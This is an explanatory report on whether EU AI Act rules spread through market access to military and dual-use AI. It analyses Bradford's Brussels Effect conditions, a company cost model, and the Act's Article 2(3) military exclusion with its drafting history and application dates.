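# Do regional AI rules spread through market access when the technology is military or dual-use?

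## How rules spread through market access

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules to the rest of the world through the pull of the EU's market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the name. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) uses it to explain why EU rules on matters as different as antitrust, privacy and the environment shape business far outside Europe. A foreign company must meet EU rules to sell in the EU. Once it has redesigned its product, selling that design everywhere is often cheaper than keeping a second one for countries with laxer rules. Scholars had already described a smaller version inside the United States, the California Effect, in which manufacturers adopt California's strict standards for all fifty states.

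Many people expected the EU AI Act to spread the same way. The Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The Council of the EU announced that the Act "can set a global standard", a claim that *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* calls self-congratulatory. But the Act does not cover AI for military, defence or national security purposes. Since a company may sell much the same model to a hospital and to an army, it is an open question whether the civilian rules still affect the military product.

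### An example: the charging port

Phone chargers are a simple example of the mechanism. In October 2022 the Council of the EU approved the Common Charger Directive. It requires every new mobile phone on sale in the EU to support USB-C charging from 28 December 2024, and laptops from 28 April 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU common charger rules* (2024).

Apple had the most to change, because iPhones used its own Lightning port. Its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, told a conference in 2022 that he disliked such a prescriptive law but that "we'll have to comply", according to Fox News' *Apple confirms iPhone will get USB-C charging after EU mandate*. TechSpot noted that he did not say whether iPhones sold outside Europe would change too. Apple could have complied by selling USB-C iPhones in Europe and Lightning iPhones elsewhere.

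Apple chose one iPhone design for the EU and other markets. In September 2023, fifteen months before the EU directive's deadline, it announced the iPhone 15 with a USB-C port (Apple, 2023). It opened sales in more than 40 countries and regions, including the United States, China, India and Japan. Customers in Japan therefore got a port that met the EU directive, even though the directive has no force there.

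It is harder to say whether the directive caused this. Apple does not mention the EU in its announcement and describes USB-C as "a universally accepted standard". The Star's *Apple bows to EU and unveils iPhone with USB-C charger* (2023) pointed out that Apple already used USB-C on other devices, as did Samsung and other rivals. Apple might have switched anyway, perhaps some years later. Joswiak's remark is good evidence that the directive forced the change in Europe, but weak evidence that it did so in Japan.

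### De facto and de jure spread

The iPhone in Tokyo may be an example of de facto spread, in which companies follow a foreign rule where no law requires it. In de jure spread, other governments write a similar rule into their own law. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, argues that de facto spread can lead to de jure spread. Exporters that have already paid to meet the EU standard have a reason to lobby their own governments to adopt it, because the new law would also bind domestic competitors that never had to adapt. Often, though, governments don't adopt the standard. Bradford points to American antitrust, privacy and food safety, where companies do much of their business under EU rules while the United States keeps its own.

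Saudi Arabia looks like a case of de jure spread for chargers. It made USB-C compulsory for phones and a list of small devices on 1 January 2025, four days after the EU did, and set 1 April 2026 as the date for laptops (Communications, Space and Technology Commission, 2025). The Saudi list of devices closely resembles the European one, but the Saudi regulator, one of two responsible for the rule, gives convenience, lower costs and less electronic waste as its reasons and does not mention the EU. It published its timetable on 6 August 2023, five weeks before Apple unveiled the new iPhone, so Apple's decision to sell one phone worldwide cannot have prompted the Saudi rule. If the Saudi authorities were following Europe, they were probably responding to EU legislation.

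### Bradford's five conditions

Not every EU rule spreads. Bradford names five conditions that have to hold together:

1. The jurisdiction has a market so large and wealthy that foreign companies would rather adapt their products than stop selling there.
2. Its authorities have the regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and legal powers, to write rules and to punish or shut out companies that break them.
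3. It prefers strict standards, so that a product that meets its rules will usually satisfy laxer rules elsewhere.
4. Its rules apply to buyers or other targets that cannot easily move away, as consumers cannot and capital can.
5. Companies find it costly or impossible to split the product into separate versions for different markets.

The effect of market size depends on how much an industry sells in that market. An EU directive on recycling old cars and removing toxic metals from them had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with large European sales adapted. The EU's capacity to regulate also varies by subject. Bradford finds it strongest in trade and competition policy and weakest in foreign and security policy, where member states have kept most of the authority. This suggests the EU may struggle to spread rules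 on military technology.

Later writers have somewhat shifted the meaning of the fourth condition. Bradford asks whether the target of a rule can move to another jurisdiction, as a bank can move its trading out of reach of a transaction tax. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, asks whether regulation changes the demand for a product. Both matter for whether a company stays in the market, but a buyer who cannot move can still refuse to pay for a more expensive product.

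A big market, capable regulators, strict rules and captive customers are enough to make a foreign company comply inside the EU. Whether it also complies elsewhere depends on how hard it is to offer separate versions in different markets. Bradford (2021) says in *The European Union in a globalised world* that this condition explains the most in the theory. Sometimes the obstacle to separate versions is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger ended worldwide, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in only some countries. More often the obstacle is cost. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product. Where separate versions are cheap, the rule does not spread. Film distributors gave DVDs region codes to sell different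 discs in different places, and a multinational can pay the European minimum wage in Europe without paying it anywhere else.

Apple changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide in response to EU rules, but it changed how users can install apps only in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, obliged Apple to let users install apps from outside its own App Store. Apple allowed rival app stores, but the changes "only apply to apps available and distributed to users in the EU", according to its *Update on apps distributed in the European Union*. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes a coming update that will let EU users keep installing apps from these stores for 90 days while they travel abroad. Making iPhones with a second type of port would require a second production line, whereas a second set of permissions is mostly a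 matter of code. Apple also had commissions to protect outside Europe.

AI products could fall on either side. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected much of the Digital Markets Act to stay in Europe for roughly these reasons. They thought the AI Act, which they studied in the Commission's 2021 proposal, was more likely to spread. They considered de facto spread likely for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers, because a developer may have to build a compliant version differently from an early stage and then maintain two products. They thought it less likely in regional markets, including those for various government applications. Almada, writing after the AI Act was adopted, expected it to have less influence than the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, partly because companies may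 respond with separate versions and partly because other governments now want their own rules.

### Dual-use and export control

The term "dual-use" has two senses. In the broad sense, it describes anything with both civilian and military uses, such as a language model that summarises patient notes for a hospital and intercepted messages for an army. In export law, it describes an item that a government has placed on a control list because of its possible military use. In October 2022, for example, the US government added the most powerful processors used to train large AI models to its list. Much software is dual-use in the broad sense but is not on any control list.

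An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology leave a country, whereas a condition of market access applies to what enters one. For example, the US government decides which chips Nvidia may send out of America, and the EU decides which phones Apple may bring into Europe. People confuse the two kinds of rule because either can change what a customer in a third country gets.

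### Four routes to the same product

The EU's AI Act classes certain face-recognition systems as high-risk and requires them to keep records of their operation. An army outside the EU might use face-recognition software that keeps such records, made by a company in Singapore. This could come about in at least four ways.

A company with civilian customers in the EU may add the record-keeping that EU rules require, then sell the same version of its product to an army because making a second version isn't worth the trouble. Bradford calls this spread of rules through market access the Brussels Effect.

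Or legislators in the army's own country may have copied the AI Act because they admired it, passing a similar law that covers their armed forces.

Alternatively, the company may need advanced chips to run its software, and they may come from a single country whose government made record-keeping a condition of the export licence. This is supplier leverage, the power to set terms abroad by controlling a scarce input rather than access to buyers.

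Finally, the army itself may have required the records in its contract. A requirement that a government sets as a buyer, through contracts or funding rules, is a purchasing condition.

The software is the same in every case, so it can't show which route led a company to keep the records. If the EU repealed its rule, a company that had followed it to sell to European customers could drop the records, but a company whose contract required them could not. The difference matters for policy because a legislator in Brussels who mistakes a purchasing condition for the Brussels Effect will expect a stricter civilian law to restrain foreign armies, which it may not do. Only market access is being tested here, and the other routes are rival explanations.

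Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, similarly objects to loose use of the phrase "Brussels effect". He insists that foreign parliaments were engaged in de jure adoption when they copied the GDPR, not the corporate behaviour that Bradford's theory is mainly about. He also treats international agreements, and laws that apply directly to people abroad, as separate categories. Some provisions of the AI Act apply abroad in this way, because they bind a provider based anywhere in the world if customers use its system's output in the EU. A company that complies for that reason is obeying a law that applies to it, so its compliance is not de facto spread.

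Copying is the hardest route to separate from market access because, as Bradford describes, companies that have adapted to EU rules may lobby their own governments to adopt similar ones. But legislators have other reasons to copy. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that legislators may think the EU's rule is a good one, that the EU promotes its model in international bodies, and that it can make trade terms depend on adoption. Bradford adds that EU laws are detailed and available in many languages, which helps a ministry with few drafters. A foreign statute that resembles the AI Act therefore supports the market-access account only if companies adapted first and then pressed for the law.

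### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the mechanism would be a company that changed an AI product to meet an EU rule and then sold the changed product to a military or dual-use buyer where no law, licence or contract required the change. The timing should fit, and the industry should not already have been making the change for its own reasons, as it was in the charger example. Internal documents or testimony about why the company kept one version would help a great deal.

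A company would provide evidence against the theory that rules spread through market access if it sold a compliant version of its product to European civilians and a different one to armies, left the EU market, or added a safeguard for defence customers only when a contract demanded it. Compliance inside the EU is not evidence either way, because the theory and its critics both predict it.

In one such test, on web tracking, cookie banners spread beyond the EU much more widely than limits on tracking did. For *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) visited 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted each site's connections to advertising networks and other trackers. On 28% of the sites, a cookie banner appeared in all ten countries, which the researchers take as a sign of a moderate Brussels Effect. But the same sites made 50.5% fewer tracker connections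 on average when the visitor came from an EU country. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", protecting people in Europe and few others.

Even the banners are ambiguous evidence, because some sites may have been following local rules. Five of the eight non-EU countries in the study have their own opt-in consent rules, and the Australian regulator suggests a banner or pop-up as one way to offer an opt-out. The same problem will arise with AI wherever a second country has its own AI law. Outside researchers also cannot load a defence ministry's software from ten countries and compare the results, as they can with websites, so the evidence on military AI has to come from contracts, company policies and the history of comparable products.

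According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026), a regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties for civilian customers, so a company's failure to extend them to military customers is only weak evidence that the rules do not spread. A company that adopted them early and everywhere, as Apple did with its port, would be much stronger evidence that the rules spread. Analysts at CEPA, a think tank in Washington, also see the EU drifting towards the more permissive American approach, which would weaken the strict standards that the spread of rules depends on.

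## Theory: what the conditions predict for military and dual-use AI

A company that meets an EU rule for its European customers still has to decide what to sell to everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung model that decision as a comparison of profits, which applies only if the company has decided to stay in the EU market.

### The company's choice

A company that sells its compliant version outside the EU avoids the expense of a second product but earns less on each sale there. For example, it may have to pay more people to monitor the system, or lower its price because customers find the product slower. The cost of designing the compliant version doesn't affect this choice, because the company has already paid it to stay in the EU market.

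In a simplified form of the model, where the loss is the same on every sale, the company sells one compliant version everywhere if

F > c × N

F is the fixed cost of making and maintaining a second version, including its paperwork, c is the loss per sale from compliance, and N is the number of sales outside the EU. A larger market outside the EU makes EU rules less likely to spread, because the company can recover the cost of a second version from more sales.

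F depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. Tesla cut back its Autopilot driver-assistance features in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule about training data can be much more expensive to confine to Europe, since the company may have to train and maintain two models, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking".

Suppose a company sells software that lets drones recognise vehicles and people, and an EU rule requires the software to wait for an operator to confirm each detection. In this example, with invented numbers, the company expects to sell 20,000 licences to surveyors and rescue services outside the EU over the product's life. The delay costs it €40 per licence, or €800,000 in total. A second version without the delay would cost €2 million, so the company sells the compliant version everywhere.

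Armies outside the EU then order 3,000 licences. They need a separate build because the software has to run on a classified network. The company pays for that build with or without the confirmation step, so F is only the cost of removing the step, say €50,000. Soldiers under fire mind the delay more than surveyors do, and the company would have to cut its price by €400 a licence if it kept the step. That would cost €1.2 million in total, so the company removes the step. It would do so even if soldiers minded the delay no more than surveyors, because a €40 discount on 3,000 licences would still cost €120,000.

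The result changes if the EU rule affects something that both builds share. For example, the company might have to train its recognition model on different images, making it slightly worse at spotting military vehicles. If this also costs €400 a licence, the loss is again €1.2 million, but training a second model would cost €3 million, so the company sells the armies the model it trained for Europe.

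Sometimes c is negative because customers prefer the compliant product. Siegmann and Anderljung think requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are reasonably likely to spread, and most armies would prefer software that is harder to hack. But an army might have demanded the same improvements without any EU rule, so it would be hard to attribute this kind of spread to the EU.

### What the military exclusion changes

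In the drone example, the company complied so that it could sell to European civilians. A company that sells only to armies has no such customers, and because the AI Act excludes military AI, it can sell the same non-compliant software to the French army as to the Australian one. It never has to choose between complying and leaving the EU, so it never develops a compliant version that it could sell abroad. The cost of designing one, which dropped out of the inequality in the drone example, would now be an extra expense because no European sales depend on it.

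The exclusion also affects companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. Armies inside the EU belong in N, like foreign armies, because the company may sell them either version. If EU armies bought another 5,000 licences in the example, the loss from using the European recognition model would rise to €3.2 million, and a second model would cost less, at €3 million. European rearmament could therefore make the EU's civilian rules less likely to affect military products.

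### The five conditions in defence

Judged by its spending, the EU is a big enough defence market to matter. Its 27 member states spent €418 billion (roughly $490 billion at the European Defence Agency's exchange rate) in 2025, according to the agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026), which projects €454 billion for 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts 2025 military spending at $954 billion for the US, an estimated $336 billion for China and $2,887 billion for the world. The EU's share of the world total is about 17%, although the two organisations count spending differently. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the overall AI market at 15% or more, so it isn't an unusually small customer for defence.

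The American market is likely to grow again. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quotes SIPRI's Nan Tian as saying Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026.

Only part of this money could be spent on AI. EU governments spent €115 billion on equipment and €17 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the Council of the EU. They mostly buy separately, and the European Defence Agency reports that joint procurement remains below target. A supplier that loses a contract in one country can still bid in another, whereas Apple could not have kept launching Lightning phones in any EU country. A defence company can also earn all of this money without following the AI Act.

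The EU's regulatory capacity is also concentrated on civilian AI. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes how the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, while national market surveillance authorities check high-risk systems. Neither has power under the Act over a targeting system that a company builds for an army. If a company sells the same general-purpose model to civilians and armies, the AI Office can still require changes for the civilian market, and the army may receive them too.

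The third condition, strict standards, is not met for purely military AI. The Act sets no requirements for it, so any army with its own testing policy is stricter. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, found the Act stricter than other countries' practice in a few areas, including its duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with the greatest potential impact. They also mention its bans, but a ban rarely changes a product, because a company can keep selling the banned system wherever it is legal.

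Military rules may also conflict with the Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how they perform after sale, but an army may refuse to let any data leave a classified network. The provider would then need a separate version regardless of cost. Siegmann and Anderljung set this possibility aside by assuming, for simplicity, that a product that complies in the EU is legal everywhere else.

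On the fourth condition, an army can't move to another country to escape a rule, but it can refuse the product. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers outside the EU are more sensitive to any loss of quality because they can choose between compliant and non-compliant products. They also note that human oversight could slow a system down. An army may care little about the price of drone software but a great deal about its speed. Unlike someone buying a phone, it can also pay a company to build what it wants.

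AI companies find the EU hard to leave. OpenAI's chief executive suggested in May 2023 that the AI Act might lead the company to withdraw ChatGPT from Europe, but dropped the threat the same week, as Almada and Radu recall. Large developers will therefore probably keep making civilian products that comply with EU rules, which is the first step towards any spread of those rules.

The fifth condition, the difficulty of making separate versions, matters most for defence. Almada and Radu expect rules to spread little through public-sector software, because suppliers already tailor it to each customer. They expect more spread through general-purpose models. Few companies can afford the data and computing power to train one, many others build on the results, and even a large developer may find a separate European model too expensive. An army that buys a product built on such a model gets the developer's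 training changes, but not necessarily the filters and confirmation screens that another company added afterwards.

Reputation can also discourage a company from making separate versions. Siegmann and Anderljung mention criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and protests by technology workers against working with the military. An AI company might face similar anger for giving armies a version without safeguards, though fewer people will find out if the contract is secret.

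### The forecast for government customers

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that the Act would spread less through government applications, such as policing and border control, because they expected governments to prefer systems developed close to home. Few companies would then sell a European design abroad. They argue that EU chemicals rules spread because multinationals dominate that industry, while EU metals rules did not spread, because metal companies mostly sell within their own region. Their one piece of evidence on border control, which they call anecdotal, is that nearly all the participants in iBorderCtrl, a project to use AI at the EU's borders, were EU organisations.

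Armies also prefer domestic suppliers, but the arms trade is more international than border control. According to SIPRI, Pakistan ordered aircraft and missiles from China in 2025. So the comparison with metals may make defence look more closed than it is.

Siegmann and Anderljung saw three ways the forecast could fail. Governments might buy from global suppliers. The general-purpose models behind government systems might need deep changes to comply. Or buyers might come to see the EU's requirements as a mark of quality.

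Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast for general-purpose models has become more plausible. They said it depended partly on whether the final law would include duties for such models. The Commission's original proposal had none, but the final law has them. The forecast for government applications has not been properly tested, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. In March 2025, Almada thought that assessing the Act's influence would require evidence that did not yet exist.

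### Doubts about the Act's influence

Almada expects companies, and governments that want their own rules, to resist the Act. He also expects what he calls friction, because many countries lack the technical and legal expertise to apply rules like the EU's, and the Act may not be stricter than what they would write themselves. Resistance should be especially strong in defence, where few governments would want the EU to influence the design of their weapons.

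Expertise matters mainly for de jure spread, because a foreign government needs experts to write and enforce a copy of the Act but not to buy a product that a company has already changed. Resistance is a more serious obstacle to de facto spread, because a government can insist on a domestic supplier or a special version. But it would have to notice the European feature and dislike it enough to pay for its removal, and a change in a model's training data is easy to miss.

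Ben Crum of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam doubts that the EU will set a global standard. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, he prefers the theory of experimentalist governance, developed by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this theory, each jurisdiction tries its own approach to a problem that nobody fully understands, watches the others' results and copies what seems to work, so no single jurisdiction sets the rules for the rest. Crum thinks the Act fits this description because it leaves many of its standards for later and relies heavily on procedure.

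He also argues that AI applications are easy to split because they work like plug-ins. A user can replace one model with another without much disruption, which isn't true of a social network. Developers such as Palantir may depend on public clients, including armies, that can set their own specifications. An army that dislikes a European safeguard can therefore change supplier or ask the current one to remove it.

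Almada and Radu's account of general-purpose models is a partial reply. Applications may be easy to swap, but if they all run on a few models whose developers sell in Europe, a buyer who switches applications may still get a model that complies with the Act. Crum anticipates this and points to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose efficient models suggest that scale may matter less than people thought. They disagree partly about how many developers there will be. The Act will affect armies less if they can choose from many capable models, including some not sold in the EU.

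Under Crum's theory, defence ministries that learn from one another could adopt similar safeguards without any commercial pressure from Europe. Record-keeping in several countries' military software would therefore be at least as good evidence for experimentalist governance as for the Brussels Effect.

Almada and Radu expect some of the Act's rules to spread, but fear that this will weaken the protection of fundamental rights. The Act assesses harm to rights much as product safety law assesses faulty products, by multiplying the likelihood of harm by its severity. This works badly for harms that are hard to quantify or that build up from many small intrusions. Companies and the public may still assume that a compliant system is safe for people's rights. A defence supplier could cite its civilian compliance documents when selling targeting software, even though the civilian tests were not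 designed to cover that use.

This argument is about whether spread would be good, and it doesn't make spread less likely. Its strength depends on what would happen otherwise. If a foreign army has no rules for testing its AI, a model with documented tests and known failure modes is probably an improvement, even if the tests miss important harms. The side effect is real if the army would otherwise have written better rules but relaxes because the supplier already complies with the Act. Almada and Radu accept that most countries have the power to add their own rights protections, though some lack the technical resources.

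Neither the optimists nor the sceptics expect software tailor-made for governments to spread EU rules abroad. They disagree mainly about general-purpose models, so evidence from military customers would be most informative there.

### Predictions

According to the theory, EU rules should have the least effect on software that a company makes only for armies, more on civilian software that it adapts for them, and the most on general-purpose models that it sells to both. Estimating the size of these effects would require real values for F, c and N, but published estimates mostly measure other things. Siegmann and Anderljung report that the Commission expected the Act to add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and that a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%. Much of that is the cost of complying at all, which a company pays whether it makes one version or two.

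Even without those values, the theory implies patterns that researchers could look for. The first two concern military-only products, and the others concern products or models that a company also sells to civilians.

1. Companies that sell only to armies will not adopt the Act's requirements unless a contract, a licence or another law tells them to. Those that supply EU armies will be no more likely to adopt them than those that don't.
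2. When the EU tightens, relaxes or postpones its civilian rules, military-only products will stay the same. If they change, something other than market access is probably responsible, such as a ministry that has copied the rules into its contracts.
3. Where civilians and armies use the same underlying model, changes to its training will reach armies more often than changes that a company can switch off, such as usage filters or confirmation screens. The theory would be in trouble if armies routinely received the switches and not the training.
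4. Armies that buy a standard commercial product will get more of its European safeguards than armies that order a separate build from the same company. The difference should be greatest for safeguards that slow the product down, and small or absent for those that armies want anyway, such as protection against hacking.

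## Legal text: where the EU AI Act stops applying

The AI Act's military exclusion can cover one use of a system but not another. A camera system can be outside the Act while soldiers use it to guard a base, and inside it the next day when police use it at a football match. The legal text shows which sales and uses the Act reaches, but not how companies behave, since they may follow rules that don't bind them or ignore rules that do.

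### Article 2(3), clause by clause

The AI Act's military exclusion is in Article 2(3). The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision in *Article 2 Scope* with the related recitals, which are the paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a duty on its own.

Under the first part of Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' national security powers, even when a state hands the work to a private company. This follows Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

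The next sentence, which people usually call the military exclusion, exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone markets, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes".

The phrase "where and in so far" points to a separate test for each sale and each use, although "exclusively" might suggest that a single civilian customer brings the whole product under the Act, including sales to armies. Recital 24 combines the two ideas (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). If a company markets one system for both military and civilian purposes, the system falls within the Act and the company should make it comply, but an army can still use it for military purposes without following the Act.

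Whether a system counts as exclusively military therefore depends a good deal on the company's own paperwork. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that markets a system to soldiers and airport managers in the same brochure has a mixed-purpose system. If it gives the army a separate build with a separate manual, it can argue that this build is exclusively military.

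The exclusion also applies to systems used "with or without modification", so an army may buy off-the-shelf civilian software and use it outside the Act, retrained or not. The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers both soldiers and contractors who operate the software.

The Act binds foreign companies if customers use their systems' output in the EU, but the last sentence of Article 2(3) makes an exception for purely military use. Suppose a Canadian company analyses satellite images on its own servers and sends the results to Poland. The Act can apply to the company if the Polish forestry service receives the results, but not if the Polish army receives them for purely military purposes.

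The EU AI Act doesn't cover AI systems sold and used wholly outside the EU, so the Australian army's use of such a system would be exempt even without Article 2(3), the military exclusion. Deleting the exclusion would therefore give foreign armies no new legal protection. It could affect them only indirectly, by obliging companies that supply EU armies to develop a compliant product, which they might also sell abroad.

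### How the exclusion widened

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital narrowed the exclusion to uses that fall entirely under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a compromise text after 18 member states had sent written comments. That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added national security to the exclusion. It replaced the recital's link to foreign and security policy with the argument that public international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force. It also added the principle that a military system comes under the Act once someone uses it for another purpose.

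A year later the Council's negotiating position also covered defence, and exempted both the marketing and the use of such systems. Several member states had wanted this, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. When the Council and the European Parliament reached a deal on 8 December 2023, Agence Europe described the security provisions as a victory for the Council. The deal exempted military use even by outside contractors.

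France led the campaign for the national security exemptions, according to internal documents that journalists obtained for Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that there were more than 100 documents, and names Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria among the countries that supported France. This reporting mostly concerns surveillance by police and border agencies, and explains less about weapons, which the Commission had exempted from the start.

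The final text is stricter than the 2021 proposal in one respect. Under the proposal, a company could have argued that a system "developed" exclusively for an army stayed exempt even if it was later put to civilian use. The final text drops the word "developed", so a system's military origin doesn't exempt later civilian uses.

### What stays inside

The Act still covers police work. Its definition of law enforcement includes preventing and investigating crime and "safeguarding against and preventing threats to public security". Whether the Act applies depends on the purpose for which a system is used, whichever agency uses it. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* points out that the Act does not apply when police use a system for national security. By the same reasoning, it does apply when soldiers use one to help control a crowd.

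The Act is lenient towards police, however. Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing, lists exceptions to the bans on profiling and on facial recognition in public places, along with special secrecy for police systems. Foreign police forces and international organisations that cooperate with the EU are exempt if they provide adequate safeguards, which the Act doesn't define. A company may therefore have to change its product less to sell it to police than to sell it to a hospital.

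Any later civilian use also brings a military system within the Act. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says this holds even for brief use. Under Recital 24, the organisation that uses the system for the new purpose should make sure it complies. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (2025), Constantino and van der Linden think such a system would probably count as high-risk and need a CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, but they doubt that anyone can guarantee this will happen.

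### National security and public security

The boundary between national security and public security matters because a government can avoid the Act by classifying a threat as a matter of national security. In the leading case, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The case concerned telecoms companies that stored and processed customers' data for national security purposes.

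The Court also defined national security to cover activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic political, economic or social structures, or directly threaten its people, as terrorism does. A threat to national security differs in its nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crime, which falls under public security. The Court has allowed indiscriminate data retention for a limited period where the circumstances are concrete enough, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*.

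These definitions are hard for a company to apply. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes that another EU regulation describes public security in much the same terms as national security, including threats to the survival of the population and to military interests. The two differ partly in how immediate the threat is. A company can't know that when it puts a product on sale, perhaps years before anyone uses it.

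Vogiatzoglou also argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with the judgment. The Court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity and held that EU law applies when a state imposes duties on private companies. The AI Act's exclusion covers private companies too. Since the Court's case law interprets the EU treaties, which rank above the Act, a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

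This is a good argument that the EU was free to regulate security AI, as Constantino and van der Linden also conclude, but a weaker argument that it had to. In *La Quadrature du Net*, governments were trying to escape existing EU rules, whereas here the EU's own legislators decided how far a new law should go. Judges usually interpret security exceptions strictly, but they have little room to narrow a phrase as explicit as "regardless of the type of entity".

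Even where the AI Act's exclusion applies, EU data protection law still covers a security agency's AI if it uses personal data that an internet provider or another private company collected. Vogiatzoglou concludes that a system falls outside that law only if it processes no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU.

### One drone detector, four users

Take an invented company whose system uses radar, cameras and AI to spot small drones.

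A French army unit buys it to protect an air base. The Act does not cover this use, whether soldiers or contractors watch the screens. If the company sells this build only to armies, it has no duties under the Act for the sale.

A border force buys the same system to catch smugglers who fly cigarettes over a river. The Act applies because this is law enforcement. If the government says the force is watching for a hostile state's drones, it can claim the national security exclusion for the same system in the same place.

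Even when the Act applies, most of its heavy duties cover only high-risk systems, and software that recognises only drones may not be high-risk. If the cameras also identify the pilot by face, the system probably is, because the European Commission's *AI Act* lists remote biometric identification among the high-risk uses. It also bans live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

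An airport that buys the system to keep drones away from aircraft is plainly using it for a civilian purpose. The Commission treats AI safety components in transport infrastructure as high-risk, and a detector that prevents collisions seems to be one. But the Act leaves most requirements for some sectors, including civil aviation, to their own legislation. Aviation rules may later impose equivalent requirements on the airport's detector.

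Finally, the army lends its detector to the police for a weekend summit. The Act applies once the police use it for public security, and they should make sure it complies. That may be impossible, because the manufacturer holds the records of how it trained the system and some of the data may be classified. If the army had bought the airport's version and that version already complied, the police would not need to do any further compliance work.

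An EU army that expects to lend equipment therefore has a modest reason to buy the compliant version from the start. An army outside the EU has this reason only if it plans to lend equipment to someone in Europe.

The company still has to choose how many versions to make. Vogiatzoglou writes that suppliers to both markets "will have to develop at least two different types of systems", but nothing in the Act requires a non-compliant version, so the company can sell the compliant one to everybody. Vogiatzoglou also suspects that a system purely for national security might not be profitable. Siegmann and Anderljung make the same comparison of costs in their model.

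### When the duties begin

The police in this example have time. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It did not change Article 2(3), as Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows. The dates now in force are:

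| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope and definitions, including Article 2(3), and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
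| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement systems among the stand-alone systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk requirements begin to apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities' systems lose that exemption in 2030. A detector designed for police and sold in 2026 could therefore go almost four years without meeting the requirements, or indefinitely if the buyer were a private airport.

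Companies that want to comply early also lack most of the technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. A company that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply. Without the other standards, a company designing one compliant product to sell worldwide has to guess at some of the details.

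### Models that only armies use

The exclusion in Article 2(3) covers "AI systems", but the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models. For example, an application that summarises intercepted messages is a system, and the language model it runs on is a model. It is unclear whether a developer that supplied a model only to defence ministries would have to meet the duties for models.

The drafting history suggests that it would. In Slovenia's 2021 text, the exclusions for scientific research, product development and military use all mentioned only AI systems. The final Act added "AI models" to the first two but not to the military one. A court could reasonably conclude that the legislators intended the difference.

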